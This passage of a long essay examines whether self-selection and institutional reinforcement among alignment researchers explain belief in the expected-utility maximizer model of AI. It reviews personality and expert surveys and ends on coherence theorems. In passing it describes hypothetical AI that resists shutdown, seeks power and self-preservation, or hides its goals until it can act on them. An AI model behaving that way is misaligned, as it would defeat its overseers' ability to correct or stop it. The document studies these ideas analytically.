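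AE Studio also asked respondents to describe the typical alignment researcher, and had a language model summarize the answers. Respondents mentioned high intelligence, mathematical ability and high agency, and some complained of a small, insular community that a few thought leaders influence too much. These remarks fit both selection at entry and institutional reinforcement. But researchers misjudged their colleagues on some questions. They predicted that most of the field expected human-level AI within five years, but most did not. They also predicted that colleagues would see safety research and work on making AI more capable as incompatible, but most disagreed. Insiders' and critics' impressions of "alignment people" could easily be wrong in the same way.

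### Why two surveys disagree about neuroticism

AE Studio found higher neuroticism than average among both alignment researchers and effective altruists, but an older and larger survey contradicts this finding. The Effective Altruism Survey, a regular questionnaire for members of the movement, included an optional personality section in 2018, and 1,602 people answered at least some of it. The men scored *lower* on neuroticism than men of the same age in the general public, by almost 0.4 standard deviations for those in their twenties.

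Much of the conflict may come from the comparison groups. *Evaluating the complete (44-item), short (20-item) and ultra-short (10-item) versions* (Mastrascusa, Antunes and colleagues, 2023) supplied the Big Five scores that AE Studio used as population averages. Its 3,565 participants were Brazilian adults, more than 70% of them women, who answered online in the autumn of 2020. It is hard to say how a mostly male group of alignment researchers should score by comparison. Women tend to score higher than men on neuroticism, and the pandemic probably didn't lower anyone's score, so both facts should have made the researchers look calmer than average. Some other difference must have outweighed them, perhaps in how people from different countries use a rating scale. The norms are also puzzling because the published table includes scores of 0, although participants answered on a scale from 1 to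 5.

The 2018 analysis compared respondents with people of their own age and sex, which is a better method, but it measured each trait with only two items. For neuroticism, people rated how well "anxious, easily upset" and "calm, emotionally stable" described them. The samples also differed, since AE Studio's effective altruists all spent at least five hours a week on a particular cause and answered six years later.

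The 2018 result is better evidence about effective altruists in general, because its sample was about six times as large and its norms were better matched. That survey didn't report alignment researchers separately, so it's still unclear whether they are unusually anxious. AE Studio suggested that sensitivity to negative emotion helps motivate people to work on AI risk. Even if it does, anxiety would explain why someone expects a bad outcome, but not why they expect a coherent maximizer to cause it.

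### Are these people maximizers themselves?

Respondents in 2018 also answered questions about maximizing in the everyday sense of holding out for the best option instead of settling for one that is good enough. They rated statements such as "I am a maximizer" and "I will wait for the best option, no matter how long it takes." They averaged 3.47, compared with 3.52 for a sample of 335 US adults. On a related scale about how thoroughly people search through their options, they averaged 3.26, compared with 3.18 for a group of Ohio State University students.

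If people picture AI as a maximizer because they maximize in their own lives, a movement so close to alignment research should have scored high, and it did not. This counts against the simplest version of projection. It is weaker evidence against the idea that researchers project an *ideal* of reasoning. Several of the items are about shopping and restaurant menus, and a person who believes in maximizing expected utility could score as someone who settles for good enough. They won't spend an afternoon looking for a slightly better kettle, because they have better uses for the time.

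The average also doesn't show which individuals favour the maximizer model, and projection is a claim about individuals. Even in a group with an ordinary average, how people make their own choices could correlate strongly with how they imagine a machine would choose.

Scores on need for cognition, the enjoyment of effortful thinking, fit selection at entry better. The effective altruists averaged 4.35, well above samples from the United States and Britain, and their most common answer to every item, such as "The notion of thinking abstractly is appealing to me," was the highest possible. Part of the gap probably reflects the large share of men among them, since men tend to score higher on this scale. More importantly, nobody compared them with computer scientists or philosophers, who might well have scored just as high.

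People who scored lower on perspective-taking were slightly more likely to prioritize long-term risks over global poverty and mental health, even after the analysts controlled for age and sex. This weak association gives limited support to a critic who could argue that people who rarely imagine other points of view are more likely to project their own onto a machine. The long-term risks included pandemics and nuclear war as well as AI, and the perspective-taking scale measured habits such as putting oneself in the shoes of a person one is upset with, which is quite different from imagining an artificial mind. Openness did not distinguish people who put AI safety first from those who would give it no resources.

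### Predicting researchers' positions from their scores

AE Studio also tried to predict alignment researchers' views from their personality and values scores. It used a random forest, a program that builds many decision trees, each from a random part of the data. A tree might check whether a person scores above 3.5 on liberty, then whether they score below 4 on openness, and then guess whether they support a pause. The program picks the answer that the most trees guessed. AE Studio gave rarer answers extra weight so that the program couldn't score well just by always guessing the most common one.

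Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop (2024) report in *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* that the program, a random forest, predicted positions on a range of alignment questions significantly better than chance. They charted its accuracy against chance but gave no figures in the text. They also didn't describe how they separated the people used to train it from those used to test it, which matters because a random forest can nearly memorize a sample of only 125 people. AE Studio published the anonymized data and code in a repository called *alignment survey dashboard*, so others can rerun the analysis.

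The liberty score was the most useful one for predicting whether a researcher supported a pause, which is plausible because a pause would probably mean governments restricting what companies do. The self-control score was the most useful for predicting how promising a researcher considered work on controlling AI. But a random forest ranks scores by how much they improve its predictions, and the ranking doesn't show whether high self-control went with more enthusiasm or less. The result is therefore not good evidence of projection, in which people who control themselves place their hopes in controlling machines. With so many scores and questions, a few pairings will also look meaningful by chance.

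Even a reliable prediction wouldn't show that temperament influenced anybody's views. If younger researchers were both more anxious and more likely to favour a pause, anxiety would predict support for a pause even if it didn't contribute to that support. None of the questions were about whether advanced AI will have one stable goal, so the classifier shows at most that personality is associated with some opinions about alignment.

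The survey question closest to the goal-maximizer model was whether alignment is fundamentally about controlling AI or coexisting with it. Somebody who expects a maximizer with alien goals has little reason to hope for coexistence. Women were slightly less likely than men to choose control. However, 84% of the sample was male and men outnumbered women nine to one, so there were only about a dozen women, and one or two different answers could have changed the result noticeably. Among 719 MATS applicants, women were more drawn than men to AI governance and cooperative AI. The interest with the largest male majority was mechanistic interpretability, the study of the inner workings of trained networks, which is far removed from abstract argument about ideal agents.

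AE Studio also reported one correlation between temperament and a liking for theory. Economists and psychologists describe how steeply people discount the future with a number called k:

value today = amount ÷ (1 + k × delay in days)

Someone who is indifferent between $50 now and $100 in 100 days has a discount rate (k) of 0.01, and less patient people have a higher k. Alignment researchers with a higher k were more likely to see promise in theoretical work (r = 0.19, p = 0.03). AE Studio suggested that people who discount the future feel less urgency, and so are more open to research without immediate uses. The opposite result would have been just as easy to explain, since patient people might like research that pays off late.

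The correlation would account for less than 4% of the variation in support for theory, and it may be due to chance. A p-value of 0.03 means that if there were no real relationship, a correlation at least this strong would turn up 3% of the time. AE Studio measured about a dozen traits and asked about many opinions. If it compared 12 traits with 20 opinions, it would have made 240 comparisons, and chance alone would produce about seven results with p-values of 0.03 or lower. The Bonferroni correction, a common remedy, multiplies each p-value by the number of comparisons, so even two comparisons would raise this one to 0.06, above the usual threshold of 0.05.

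If the correlation is real, it fits the self-selection hypothesis badly. The hypothesis is that the goal-maximizer model appeals to people who act for distant consequences, and those people should have a low k. Respondents were also most enthusiastic about testing models and studying their inner workings, and least enthusiastic about theoretical work such as provably safe designs. An interest in theorems about ideal agents therefore doesn't seem to have been the main thing that attracted people to alignment by 2024.

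### What happens in other fields

Philosophers also argue about questions that evidence rarely settles, and researchers have studied their temperaments more carefully. In *The psychology of philosophy*, Yaden and Anderson (2021) surveyed 314 professional philosophers on 30 classic questions, such as whether God exists and whether people have free will. They counted each possible answer as a separate view, which gave them 70 views to compare with each trait. After a Bonferroni correction for all 70, no Big Five trait correlated significantly with any view.

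Interest in numbers predicted philosophers' views better. Philosophers who said they liked numerical information, such as tables and graphs in newspaper stories, were more likely to be consequentialists, who judge actions by their outcomes (r = 0.22). Yaden and Anderson had predicted such a link, and it remained significant after the statistical correction. Consequentialism is the major ethical theory closest to expected-utility maximization, so this is the best evidence from philosophy that taste is related to a maximizing picture of choice. Consequentialism did not correlate significantly with the philosophers' self-rated skill with numbers or their scores on three trick questions that test careful thinking. Liking numbers may lead people to consequentialism, or consequentialists may come to like numbers because their theory requires them to compare outcomes.

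The survey also included Newcomb's problem, a decision theory puzzle about whether to take one box or two when a reliable predictor has already decided what to put inside. Alignment theorists have argued about it for years. No correlation involving Newcomb's problem remained significant after correction.

Byrd's *Great Minds Do Not Think Alike* found that philosophers who thought more reflectively were more likely to believe that science reveals the fundamental nature of the world, while less reflective philosophers were more likely to believe in God. Both links remained after adjusting for other differences between the philosophers. In their essay *The prejudices of philosophers*, Yaden and Anderson write that philosophers form their views mostly by weighing arguments, not through temperament.

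The closest parallel to the dispute about AI comes from psychology, where researchers disagree about whether humans are rational maximizers. Sulik, Rim and colleagues (2025) surveyed 7,973 researchers in psychology and related fields in *Differences in psychologists' cognitive traits are associated with scientific divides*. Petrova (2026) describes the results in more detail in *Psychological traits of scientists predict their theories and research methods*. Researchers comfortable with ambiguity tended to reject the idea that people always act from rational self-interest, and were less likely to see the brain as a computer. Those with a strong need for structure preferred logical, rule-based explanations of behaviour. Even among psychologists who studied the same topic with the same methods, those with similar cognitive traits were more likely to cite the same papers.

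The maximizer model applies to machines the same theory of rational choice that these psychologists were arguing about. If temperament influences opinions about human rationality, it probably influences opinions about artificial rationality too. But the effects in psychology were small, and only 3% of the people invited took part. Even if a liking for structure influenced some psychologists' views of people, those views could still be right.

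Temperament can correlate only weakly with views among alignment researchers even if it strongly affected who joined the field. Suppose that among all computer scientists, enjoyment of abstract argument correlates at 0.5 with finding the maximizer model convincing, and that only the 20% who enjoy such argument most go into alignment. Because the people who join vary less in this trait, the correlation among them falls to about 0.26. A survey of alignment researchers alone would therefore greatly understate the effect of temperament. Measuring the full effect requires including people who never joined.

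### The missing study

Newer surveys haven't filled this gap. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) recorded the backgrounds of about 540 AI researchers, but it was about whether AI could have experiences. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) asked 111 AI experts about their beliefs and their familiarity with safety research, and a February 2026 survey of leaders in the field asked about risk, timelines and priorities. No study has yet measured the same people's traits and their models of AI agents before and after they enter the field.

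Such a study could recruit people as they apply to introductory courses and programmes such as MATS, and compare them with computer-science students of the same age who have not applied. Both groups would fill in questionnaires before reading anything about alignment, as far as that is still possible. The questionnaires should cover need for cognition, tolerance of ambiguity and interest in numbers. The maximizing scale may miss people's *ideal* of reasoning. To capture it, the researchers could give participants Allais's gambles, point out any inconsistency in their choices, and let them revise. People who change their answers, as Savage did, presumably want their preferences to be coherent.

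Newcomers cannot say whether they accept a model they have never heard of, so the researchers should ask them to predict what an AI would do. For example, participants could read about a robot that developers rewarded for tidying rooms and then moved to a building where the untidiest room is locked. They would estimate how likely the robot is to look for a key, tidy whatever it can reach, or stop. Somebody who pictures a maximizer should expect it to look for the key. If the researchers then run the experiment, they can find out whether a trait goes with more accurate predictions or just with a particular kind of prediction.

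Researchers should also give half the participants a sound argument about AI agents and the other half a version with a hidden flaw. This would test whether people who love abstract thinking are persuaded as easily by the flawed version as by the sound one. If they reject the flawed version more often than other people do, selection may have filled the field with better judges of such arguments.

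Following everyone for several years, including those who leave, would separate the argument filter from institutional reinforcement. Suppose 400 newcomers give the maximizer model an average probability of 50%. Two years later, 200 of them still work on alignment, and their average is 65%. If those 200 already averaged 65% at the start, the departure of sceptics would explain the rise without anyone changing their mind. If they started at 50%, the field changed their minds, through good arguments or social pressure. Comparing applicants who were barely accepted with those who narrowly missed out would help show how much of the change came from taking part, because the two groups should have been nearly identical beforehand.

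The study would have to be larger than AE Studio's. To have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.2, it would need about 190 people for a single comparison, or about 440 with a correction for 70 comparisons. Two rounds of MATS applications would supply enough people at the start, although many would drop out.

Two projects have collected relevant data, but neither combined personality measures with detailed questions about how AI agents will behave. In *Predicting researcher interest in AI alignment*, Gates (2022) used 97 interviews with AI researchers to look for signs of who would become interested in alignment, including whether a conversation still had an effect months later. Gates called the process messy. In a comment on *Analysis of AI safety surveys for field building insights*, a contributor offered to share data on participants' attitudes before and after Alignment Jams,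 a series of alignment events.

Even a perfect study would test only how selection works now. Today's applicants grew up with chatbots, and many of them want to study trained models. The people who adopted the maximizer model in the 2000s had no such systems to study, and it is too late to measure what they were like before they read about it.

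## Expert surveys, fieldwork and models of how arguments filter people

The economist Philip Trammell described how a series of arguments filters the people who hear it, because those who are unconvinced leave. *But Have They Engaged With The Arguments?* (Noosphere89, 2025) reproduces and extends his account.

### How a filter produces agreement

In Trammell's model, people hear a first round of arguments for an unusual claim, such as that AI safety is the best use of philanthropic money or that Sikhism is true. How compelling an argument seems to a listener is its true strength plus a random error. Listeners who aren't impressed enough drop out. The others explain why they still object, the advocate replies with a second round of arguments, and the process repeats. After a few rounds, most of the people still in the conversation believe the claim.

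Suppose 1,000 people hear three arguments for the maximizer model, and each person leaves at the first one that fails to persuade them. If the model is false and each argument persuades half of its hearers, 500 people stay for the second argument, 250 stay for the third, and 125 end up convinced. If the model is true and this makes each argument slightly better, so that each persuades 60%, 216 people end up convinced. Everyone who remains accepts the model in both cases, so polling them gives no evidence about whether it is true. The size of the group does, because it is about 1.7 times as large if the model is true.

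To use this evidence, the visitor needs to know how many people heard the first argument and how many people a false argument would have persuaded. Both numbers are hard to get. The model might also be false and have gained its 216 converts because its advocates write well.

Trammell was more worried about long chains of plausible steps. If an argument has ten steps and 80% of the people who hear each step accept it, about 107 out of 1,000 people will accept all ten. The other 893 each think there is a flaw, but they object to different steps. Believers can therefore truthfully tell each critic that four-fifths of the people who considered that step accepted it, even though most of the original group rejected the argument. The critics may be right that there is a flaw somewhere, because if each step independently has an 80% chance of being true, the chance that all ten are true is 11%.

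These calculations assume that accepting one argument doesn't make a person more likely to accept the next. If half of all listeners accept every argument of this style and the other half accept none, 500 people remain after three arguments or after thirty. The size of the group then depends only on how many listeners were receptive to begin with, so the selection happens at entry rather than through the arguments. A commenter on Noosphere89's post suggested another variation, in which people sample all the arguments and leave when they are generally fed up, but thought it would make little difference.

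A filter can also explain why a field's critics seem uninformed. Another commenter long hesitated to accept the case for AI risk, suspecting that clever arguers could make a false case look good. Over four years, reading critics who didn't seem to understand the main points helped change this person's mind. Noosphere89 agreed that bad criticism is some evidence for a claim. But it is weak evidence, because people who reject the first argument have little reason to study later ones, and their criticism will look ignorant to people who have studied them even if the claim is false.

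An implausible opening can protect the rest of a case from criticism by driving away skeptics. The writer 1a3orn, whom Noosphere89 quotes, compares this to the emails in which a supposed Nigerian official offers to share a fortune. The absurd story puts off people who would have caused the scammer trouble later. If only 10% of 1,000 listeners accept the opening claim, only 100 will examine the next one. An author who is rude to readers has a similar effect, which doesn't have to be intentional.

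In alignment, the later steps of the argument may therefore have had too little scrutiny. In 2005, many people probably stopped listening when they heard that machines might outperform humans at most intellectual work, so they never reached the claims about coherence and goals. Far more people now accept that first claim. If it used to filter people out, more of the objections to the maximizer model should now come from people who take advanced AI seriously.

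### Which arguments people look for

Selection can affect which arguments get made as well as who hears them. A member of the forecasting group Samotsvety observed that a small, intelligent community had spent a lot of time producing arguments about the danger of advanced AI, and that no community had spent as much time looking for counterarguments.

Unequal effort matters even if everybody is honest. Suppose the strengths of the possible arguments on each side follow the same bell curve. If advocates examine 100 arguments and critics examine five, the advocates' best argument will typically be about 2.5 standard deviations above the average, and the critics' best only about 1.2. A fair judge who compares these two arguments will side with the advocates.

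Other members of the group compared the situation to Christian apologetics. There are many more full-time defenders of Christian doctrine than full-time opponents, so the defenders have prepared answers to objections that most atheists have never thought through. People who defended evolution against creationists once had the same advantage, and they were right. Having more prepared arguments therefore doesn't show that a side is wrong, but it does make that side's usual success in debates weaker evidence that it is right.

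One reply is that some selection affects every widespread claim and that people can usually correct for it. People have argued about AI risk for decades and both sides have plenty of advocates, so a curious reader can find the main counterarguments with a few more minutes of searching. This is true of counterarguments that somebody has written down, such as Karnofsky's objection about tools and Drexler's alternative of bounded AI services. But searching won't turn up an objection that would take years to develop if everyone capable of developing it thought the subject was silly and worked on something else.

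### Forums, funders and prizes

Trammell's model leaves out the institutions that introduce people to the arguments and support those who stay. In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues (2024) examined four of them: online community-building through forums and career advice, AI forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. They concluded that overlapping communities interested in effective altruism, the long-term future and existential risk had merged into one, in which recruiting people and producing knowledge reinforce each other.

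They illustrate this with an imaginary computer science student who worries about the ethics of AI and joins a campus group that reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. The student finds a job through the group's forums, at a technology company building language models, and reads research papers on the same forums in the evenings. The student's friends, career plan and reading list have by then all come from one community.

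The student's story combines selection at entry, since not everyone would join the group, with institutional reinforcement afterwards. Ahmed and colleagues wanted to explain how the community develops and maintains itself, so they don't estimate how much each mechanism contributes. They also chose to study this community in depth and not to examine parallel ones, such as researchers who work on the present-day harms of AI, so it is hard to say which of these practices are unusual. Other academic fields also recruit students, reward favoured topics and award prizes, and a community with correct beliefs would need some way to spread them too.

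According to the Transformer article *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, the funder Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, had put more than $205 million into work on advanced AI since January 2024. Coefficient Giving is also Transformer's main funder. Researchers, their funders and staff at AI companies often share offices, friends and partners. To join the Alignment Forum, where much of the field publishes, people must earn the trust of existing members, and working on alignment professionally isn't enough.

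These conditions could make a whole field converge on an idea, but the example Transformer singles out is mechanistic interpretability. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, attributed its popularity to the views of Anthropic's leaders and of grantmakers. If he is right, institutions are now reinforcing interest in an experimental subject that has little to do with theorems about ideal agents.

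Experimental work also lacks outside checks. A pilot study in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) examined ten alignment papers, mostly on training with human feedback and on safety testing. None cited an independent replication, audit or outside test of its main claim. Ten papers coded by one person can't establish a precise rate, but the result gives no reason to think that machine-learning empiricists are free of the problem.

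### Why unfamiliarity goes with low concern

The best data on who knows the alignment arguments come from *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, in which Severin Field asked 111 AI experts about nine statements and eight technical terms. Most were academics. At most about ten were safety researchers, and most of those came from a Cambridge fellowship that Field also belonged to. About 10% of the people invited replied.

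Field found two clusters of statements, though the experts themselves don't divide neatly into two camps. People with the "controllable tool" view tended to agree that future AIs will have no goals of their own, that people can always switch off a badly behaved AI, and that others overstate the catastrophic risks. People with the "uncontrollable agent" view tended to expect drives for self-preservation and control to emerge in advanced AI, and to want technical researchers to be concerned about catastrophe. Field counted two statements as linked if their correlation was at least 0.25. At that minimum, the answer to one statement accounts for only about 6% of the variation in answers to the other.

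Most of the experts (63%) had never heard of the term "instrumental convergence" or had only heard the name. The abstract says that only 21% had heard of it, but that figure counts only those who knew it well or fairly well. Experts who knew the term were less likely to think that future AIs will be tools without goals (29%, against 41% of the others). Familiarity with the term also correlated at −0.23 with the belief that people overstate catastrophic risks. Field suggests that some scepticism comes more from not knowing the research than from disagreeing with it.

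An argument filter would produce the same link. Imagine 1,000 experts, of whom 200 know the alignment literature and 800 don't. Of those who know it, 60% are worried, compared with 30% of the rest. Here are two histories that would lead to exactly these numbers:

- **Ignorance.** At first, 30% of all the experts are worried. A random 200 happen to read the literature, and it persuades 60 of them, so the number of worried readers rises from 60 to 120.
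- **Filtering.** From the start, 360 experts are worried and 640 aren't. A third of the worried ones (120) read the literature, and so do an eighth of the others (80). Nobody changes their mind.

The two histories would lead to different results if somebody taught the literature to the remaining 800. The share of them who are worried should rise from 30% towards 60% if ignorance explains the link, but stay at 30% if filtering does. A survey at a single point in time can't distinguish the two explanations. Even a handful of safety researchers could also create part of the correlation, because they learn the vocabulary for their work and are much more worried than others.

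Field ran a small version of the teaching experiment. Each participant read one of four randomly chosen short texts: Stuart Russell on alignment, an older warning about technology in general, a dramatic scenario of the near future, or a magazine article that didn't mention extinction. Opinions barely changed, and the changes weren't statistically significant. This is slight evidence against the ignorance explanation. But only 87 people got past this stage, about 22 for each text, and reading for five minutes is very different from studying a literature.

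The survey also contains evidence that people can reach one of the field's conclusions without its arguments. Although most of the experts barely knew the term "instrumental convergence", 51% agreed that drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in sufficiently advanced AI. On a scale from 1 to 5, safety researchers' average agreement was 3.71, not much higher than the academics' 3.35. The groups differed far more on whether people can always turn off a misbehaving AI, with averages of 1.29 and 2.93. If selection into alignment research explained the belief in such drives, the gap on that question should have been larger, although the survey included so few safety researchers that their averages are imprecise.

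### Opinion outside and inside the field

A much larger survey suggests that few AI researchers worry most about existential risk. In the summer of 2024, a team at University College London asked AI researchers around the world what one thing about AI worried them most. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, sorted 3,718 written answers by hand and found that only 3.4% named existential risk. Malicious use was the most common answer at 10.6%, followed by misuse, misinformation and the loss of jobs.

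A further 4.0% worried about alignment and control. Karanam, who did most of the sorting, notes this larger group in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* and thinks the language of existential risk has spread beyond a niche in Silicon Valley. Even if no answer fell into both categories, only about 7% of respondents would have put something close to the field's central concern first.

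But the others don't necessarily dismiss it. Someone can believe that AI has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe in 2050 and still worry most about fraud this year. In an earlier survey of thousands of AI researchers, which Field cites, roughly 40% gave more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome. And 77% of Field's respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. O'Donovan and colleagues criticize surveys that ask for such probabilities, because the format treats researchers as forecasters and hides their uncertainty. But an open question records only what comes to mind first.

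Leaders of the safety field are much more worried. In February 2026, the organizers of an invitation-only summit on existential risk surveyed attendees and published 59 responses. The median respondent put the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 at 25%. Such a group was bound to be more worried than AI researchers in general, since people who think the risk is negligible don't spend their careers on it or get invited to such events.

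Opinion within the group varied more than a pure argument filter would predict, with estimates ranging from 5% to 95%. When asked where the community should direct more or fewer resources, 43 of the 59 wanted more work on people using AI to seize power. On average, the 59 leaned slightly towards less work on takeover by a misaligned AI, and those who expected human-level AI later accounted for nearly all of this lean. However, the question was about changes from current spending, so someone who considers misaligned AI the greatest danger could still think it already gets enough.

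One critic complained that the organizers had invited people partly because they agreed with a particular set of ideas, and had then given them memos by leading proponents of those ideas. An organizer accepted that the guest list had a slant but doubted that the memos had much influence, since many guests had already thought about the questions. Another commenter said an invitation list should represent several groups, including MIRI and supporters of a pause. MIRI is the organization most closely associated with the maximizer model, so views at a summit without the model's strongest advocates might understate its support among the field's leaders.

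The same gap affects the most detailed evidence on what insiders think. McLean (2024) interviewed 17 safety experts for the research organization FAR AI between March 2023 and February 2024. In *Big Picture AI Safety*, McLean reports more opposition to the field's traditional views than expected. McLean approached some people at MIRI, but nobody was available. McLean also sought out a variety of opinions and backgrounds, so dissenters probably made up a larger share of the interviewees than of the field.

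Seven of the 17 accepted, to some degree, the story in which an AI with the wrong goals reasons that it should seize control of the world. Two explicitly rejected it, and the others took no clear position. Nine thought the field had relied too much on theoretical arguments, especially those in Yudkowsky's essays and Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Jamie Bernardi said that today's leading systems are not the coherent expected-utility maximizers of von Neumann and Morgenstern, and that a power-seeking AI might have learned this behavior from humans instead of working out that power is useful.

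In Trammell's model, people who reject an argument leave. These nine had criticized some of the field's founding arguments but stayed, presumably because they had other reasons to think AI dangerous. Trammell's model therefore fits belief in the danger of AI better than belief in the goal-maximizer model. All the interviewees had at least some belief that AI could cause an existential catastrophe, but they didn't all accept the same account of how.

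Some interviewees themselves described selection and reinforcement. Four thought too many people adopt the views of a few leaders. Holly Elmore suspected that the field's insularity was deliberate, because rationalists wanted to work only with people who saw things as they did. Evan Hubinger explained MIRI's theoretical style more charitably. He said that when MIRI did much of that work, nobody had a highly capable general-purpose model to experiment on, so theory was the best anyone could do. He now thinks the best work is all empirical.

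### Selection for work that gets results

The self-selection hypothesis assumes that selection favours the goal-maximizer model. The alignment researcher John Wentworth argued in *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024) that selection now favours whatever produces visible results, which is mostly easier, more empirical work. He compared the field to a drunk who loses his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because the light is better there.

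In Wentworth's example, a new researcher named Alice spends a few months on how to get an AI to report what it really knows, even when the sensors people use to check on it might be wrong. She correctly realizes that she is getting nowhere and moves to policy work. Bob, also new, works on having AIs debate each other, produces some small but tangible results, and feels that he is making progress. He carries on, and funders keep paying him, since they can see his results but can't easily measure whether his work makes a catastrophe less likely.

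This could change a field quickly. In an invented example, a field starts with 100 people working on hard theoretical problems and 100 on tractable experiments, and each year 30% of the first group and 10% of the second give up. After five years, 17 theorists and 59 experimenters remain, so the share of theorists has fallen from half to 22% without anyone discovering that the theory was wrong. Wentworth accepts that the easy problems could in principle be the right ones, since this kind of selection works the same way whether they are or not.

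Wentworth also argues that an AI company head who wants to build advanced AI quickly will prefer a safety expert whose theory allows it, and that the company will then adopt that theory. Wentworth adds that researchers avoid problems they don't know how to start on, then find reasons why an easier problem is worth solving, and blames recruitment for much of this. Student effective-altruism groups have been the main source of new researchers in recent years, and Wentworth thinks most of their members lack the technical skill the hardest problems require, roughly that of a physics PhD.

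The essay assumes that most of the field is looking in the wrong place, and it offers stories about imaginary researchers instead of data. It also comes from someone whose own approach has lost ground. The claim that one's opponents are succeeding because their work is easy deserves the same suspicion as the claim that they believe in maximizers because of their temperament.

The mechanism is still plausible, and some people with different sympathies have noticed it too. AE Studio, which wants more work on neglected approaches, suspects that researchers favour testing and interpretability partly because progress there is direct, measurable and prestigious. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024*, a catalogue of research programmes, estimates that more than 100 full-time researchers evaluate what AI models can do. It describes this work as a barometer for risk and lists no traditional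 alignment problem that the work could help to solve.

Hubinger attributes the change to the arrival of capable models, which made good experiments possible. On that account, theorists should have taken up experiments themselves. If Wentworth is right, the theorists mostly left and people who had always preferred experiments replaced them. Career histories could show which happened more often. Hubinger himself changed his mind about which work was best, but one case isn't enough to decide between the two explanations.

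If Wentworth is right, both critics and defenders of the maximizer model can appeal to selection. Critics can say the model spread because it attracted a certain kind of person, and defenders can say it declined because it offered too few publishable results. Neither explanation shows whether the model is correct. Both could be true, because the first is about a small community in the 2000s and the second is about a much larger one that has language models to study.

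### Whether the maximizer model is still dominant

AE Studio found in 2024 that alignment researchers preferred testing and interpretability to theory. Practical work on current systems, such as removing deception and making goals more robust, ranked next, followed by plans to have AI solve alignment. The theoretical approaches at the bottom included corrigibility, the problem of designing an agent that accepts correction or shutdown even when its goals give it a reason to resist. That problem arises directly from the maximizer model, so its low rank suggests that researchers no longer base their priorities on the model.

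Respondents also predicted this ranking accurately, although they misjudged their colleagues' opinions on several other questions. A researcher who prefers theory therefore probably knows that most of the field doesn't, which would make it harder for the maximizer model to spread through a mistaken belief that everybody accepts it.

But a preference for experiments doesn't show what researchers expect advanced AI to be like. Somebody might test models for deception because they expect a future AI to hide its goal and behave well until it can pursue that goal safely. Hubinger, who favours empirical work, told McLean that deception is the main danger to test for and that interpretability is the only way to rule it out completely. Bernardi, who doubts that today's AI resembles the old theoretical agents, said that stories about AI takeover had inspired a kind of safety testing that wouldn't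 otherwise exist. The maximizer model can still influence which dangers researchers look for, even when few of them work on its mathematics.

None of these surveys asked whether an advanced AI will have one stable set of goals. Seven of McLean's 17 interviewees accepted the takeover story, and about half of Field's experts expected drives for self-preservation, but neither belief requires a coherent maximizer. Someone who thinks an AI might learn from human writing to seek power, but do so inconsistently, could give the same answers as someone who expects a perfect paperclip maximizer.

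## Theory: what coherence theorems prove about advanced AI

Defenders of the maximizer model cite von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem more often than any other theorem about rational choice.

### Four axioms and a theorem

The theorem concerns preferences between gambles. A gamble is a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each, and a certain outcome counts as a gamble with a probability of 100%. The agent's preferences must satisfy four axioms:

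- Completeness: The agent can rank any two gambles, in the sense that it either prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: If it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
- Independence: If it prefers A to B, it still does when each is only a possibility. For example, it prefers a 30% chance of A to a 30% chance of B, as long as the other 70% is the same in both gambles.
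- Continuity: If it prefers A to B and B to C, it would give up B for a gamble between A and C if A were likely enough, and it would keep B if C were likely enough.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent satisfies all four axioms if and only if one can assign each outcome a number, its utility, such that the agent always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility.

A delivery robot shows where these numbers come from. The robot would rather deliver a parcel today than tomorrow, and would rather deliver it tomorrow than lose it. We can give "today" a utility of 1 and "lost" a utility of 0. Completeness and continuity guarantee that there is some gamble between today and lost that the robot values exactly as much as certain delivery tomorrow. If that gamble has a 90% chance of today, then "tomorrow" has a utility of 0.9. Now suppose the robot faces a coin flip between today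 and tomorrow. Independence lets us replace "tomorrow" with the 90% gamble, so the coin flip is as good as a 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 95% chance of today. The same method turns any gamble into some chance of the best outcome, and transitivity ensures that the robot always prefers the larger chance.

The utilities only summarize preferences the robot already has. The theorem doesn't show that the robot would lose anything by violating an axiom, and it puts no limits on what the robot may want.

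### From money pumps to advanced AI

Applying the theorem to AI requires a reason to expect that an AI would satisfy the axioms. The usual reason is the money pump. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay $1 for each improvement. Starting with A, it pays a trader $1 to swap A for C, another $1 to swap C for B, and another $1 to swap B for A. It now holds A again and is $3 poorer. *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), by the research group AI Impacts, illustrates this with apples, pears and quinces. The loss is real because the agent wants all three fruits and could have spent the money on more of them.

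An agent that violates independence can also lose money. For example, an agent might prefer A to B, but prefer a coin flip between B and C to a coin flip between A and C. If it holds a ticket for the flip between A and C, it will pay a penny to exchange it for a ticket for the flip between B and C. If the coin then gives it B, it will pay a second penny to swap B for A. It ends up paying two pennies for A or one penny for C, when its original ticket would have given it the same prize for free. An agent that foresaw the second swap could keep the original ticket, so this pump works only on agents that don't plan ahead. Philosophers have designed more elaborate pumps for agents that do.

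The full argument about AI runs as follows:

1. An agent that violates any of the four axioms will, in some situations, make choices that leave it worse off by its own preferences.
2. Developers, competition and self-improvement will remove such weaknesses from advanced AI.
3. Advanced AI will therefore satisfy the axioms.
4. An agent that satisfies the axioms behaves as if it maximizes expected utility.
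5. Advanced AI will therefore behave as if it maximizes expected utility.
6. An agent that maximizes expected utility will usually pursue goals in the outside world, gather resources and resist being switched off.
7. Advanced AI will therefore usually do these things.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved only that satisfying their axioms amounts to maximizing expected utility. Critics have disputed the further claims that violating an axiom causes losses, that advanced AI will avoid those losses, and that maximizers pursue goals in the outside world.

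### Agents that cannot rank everything

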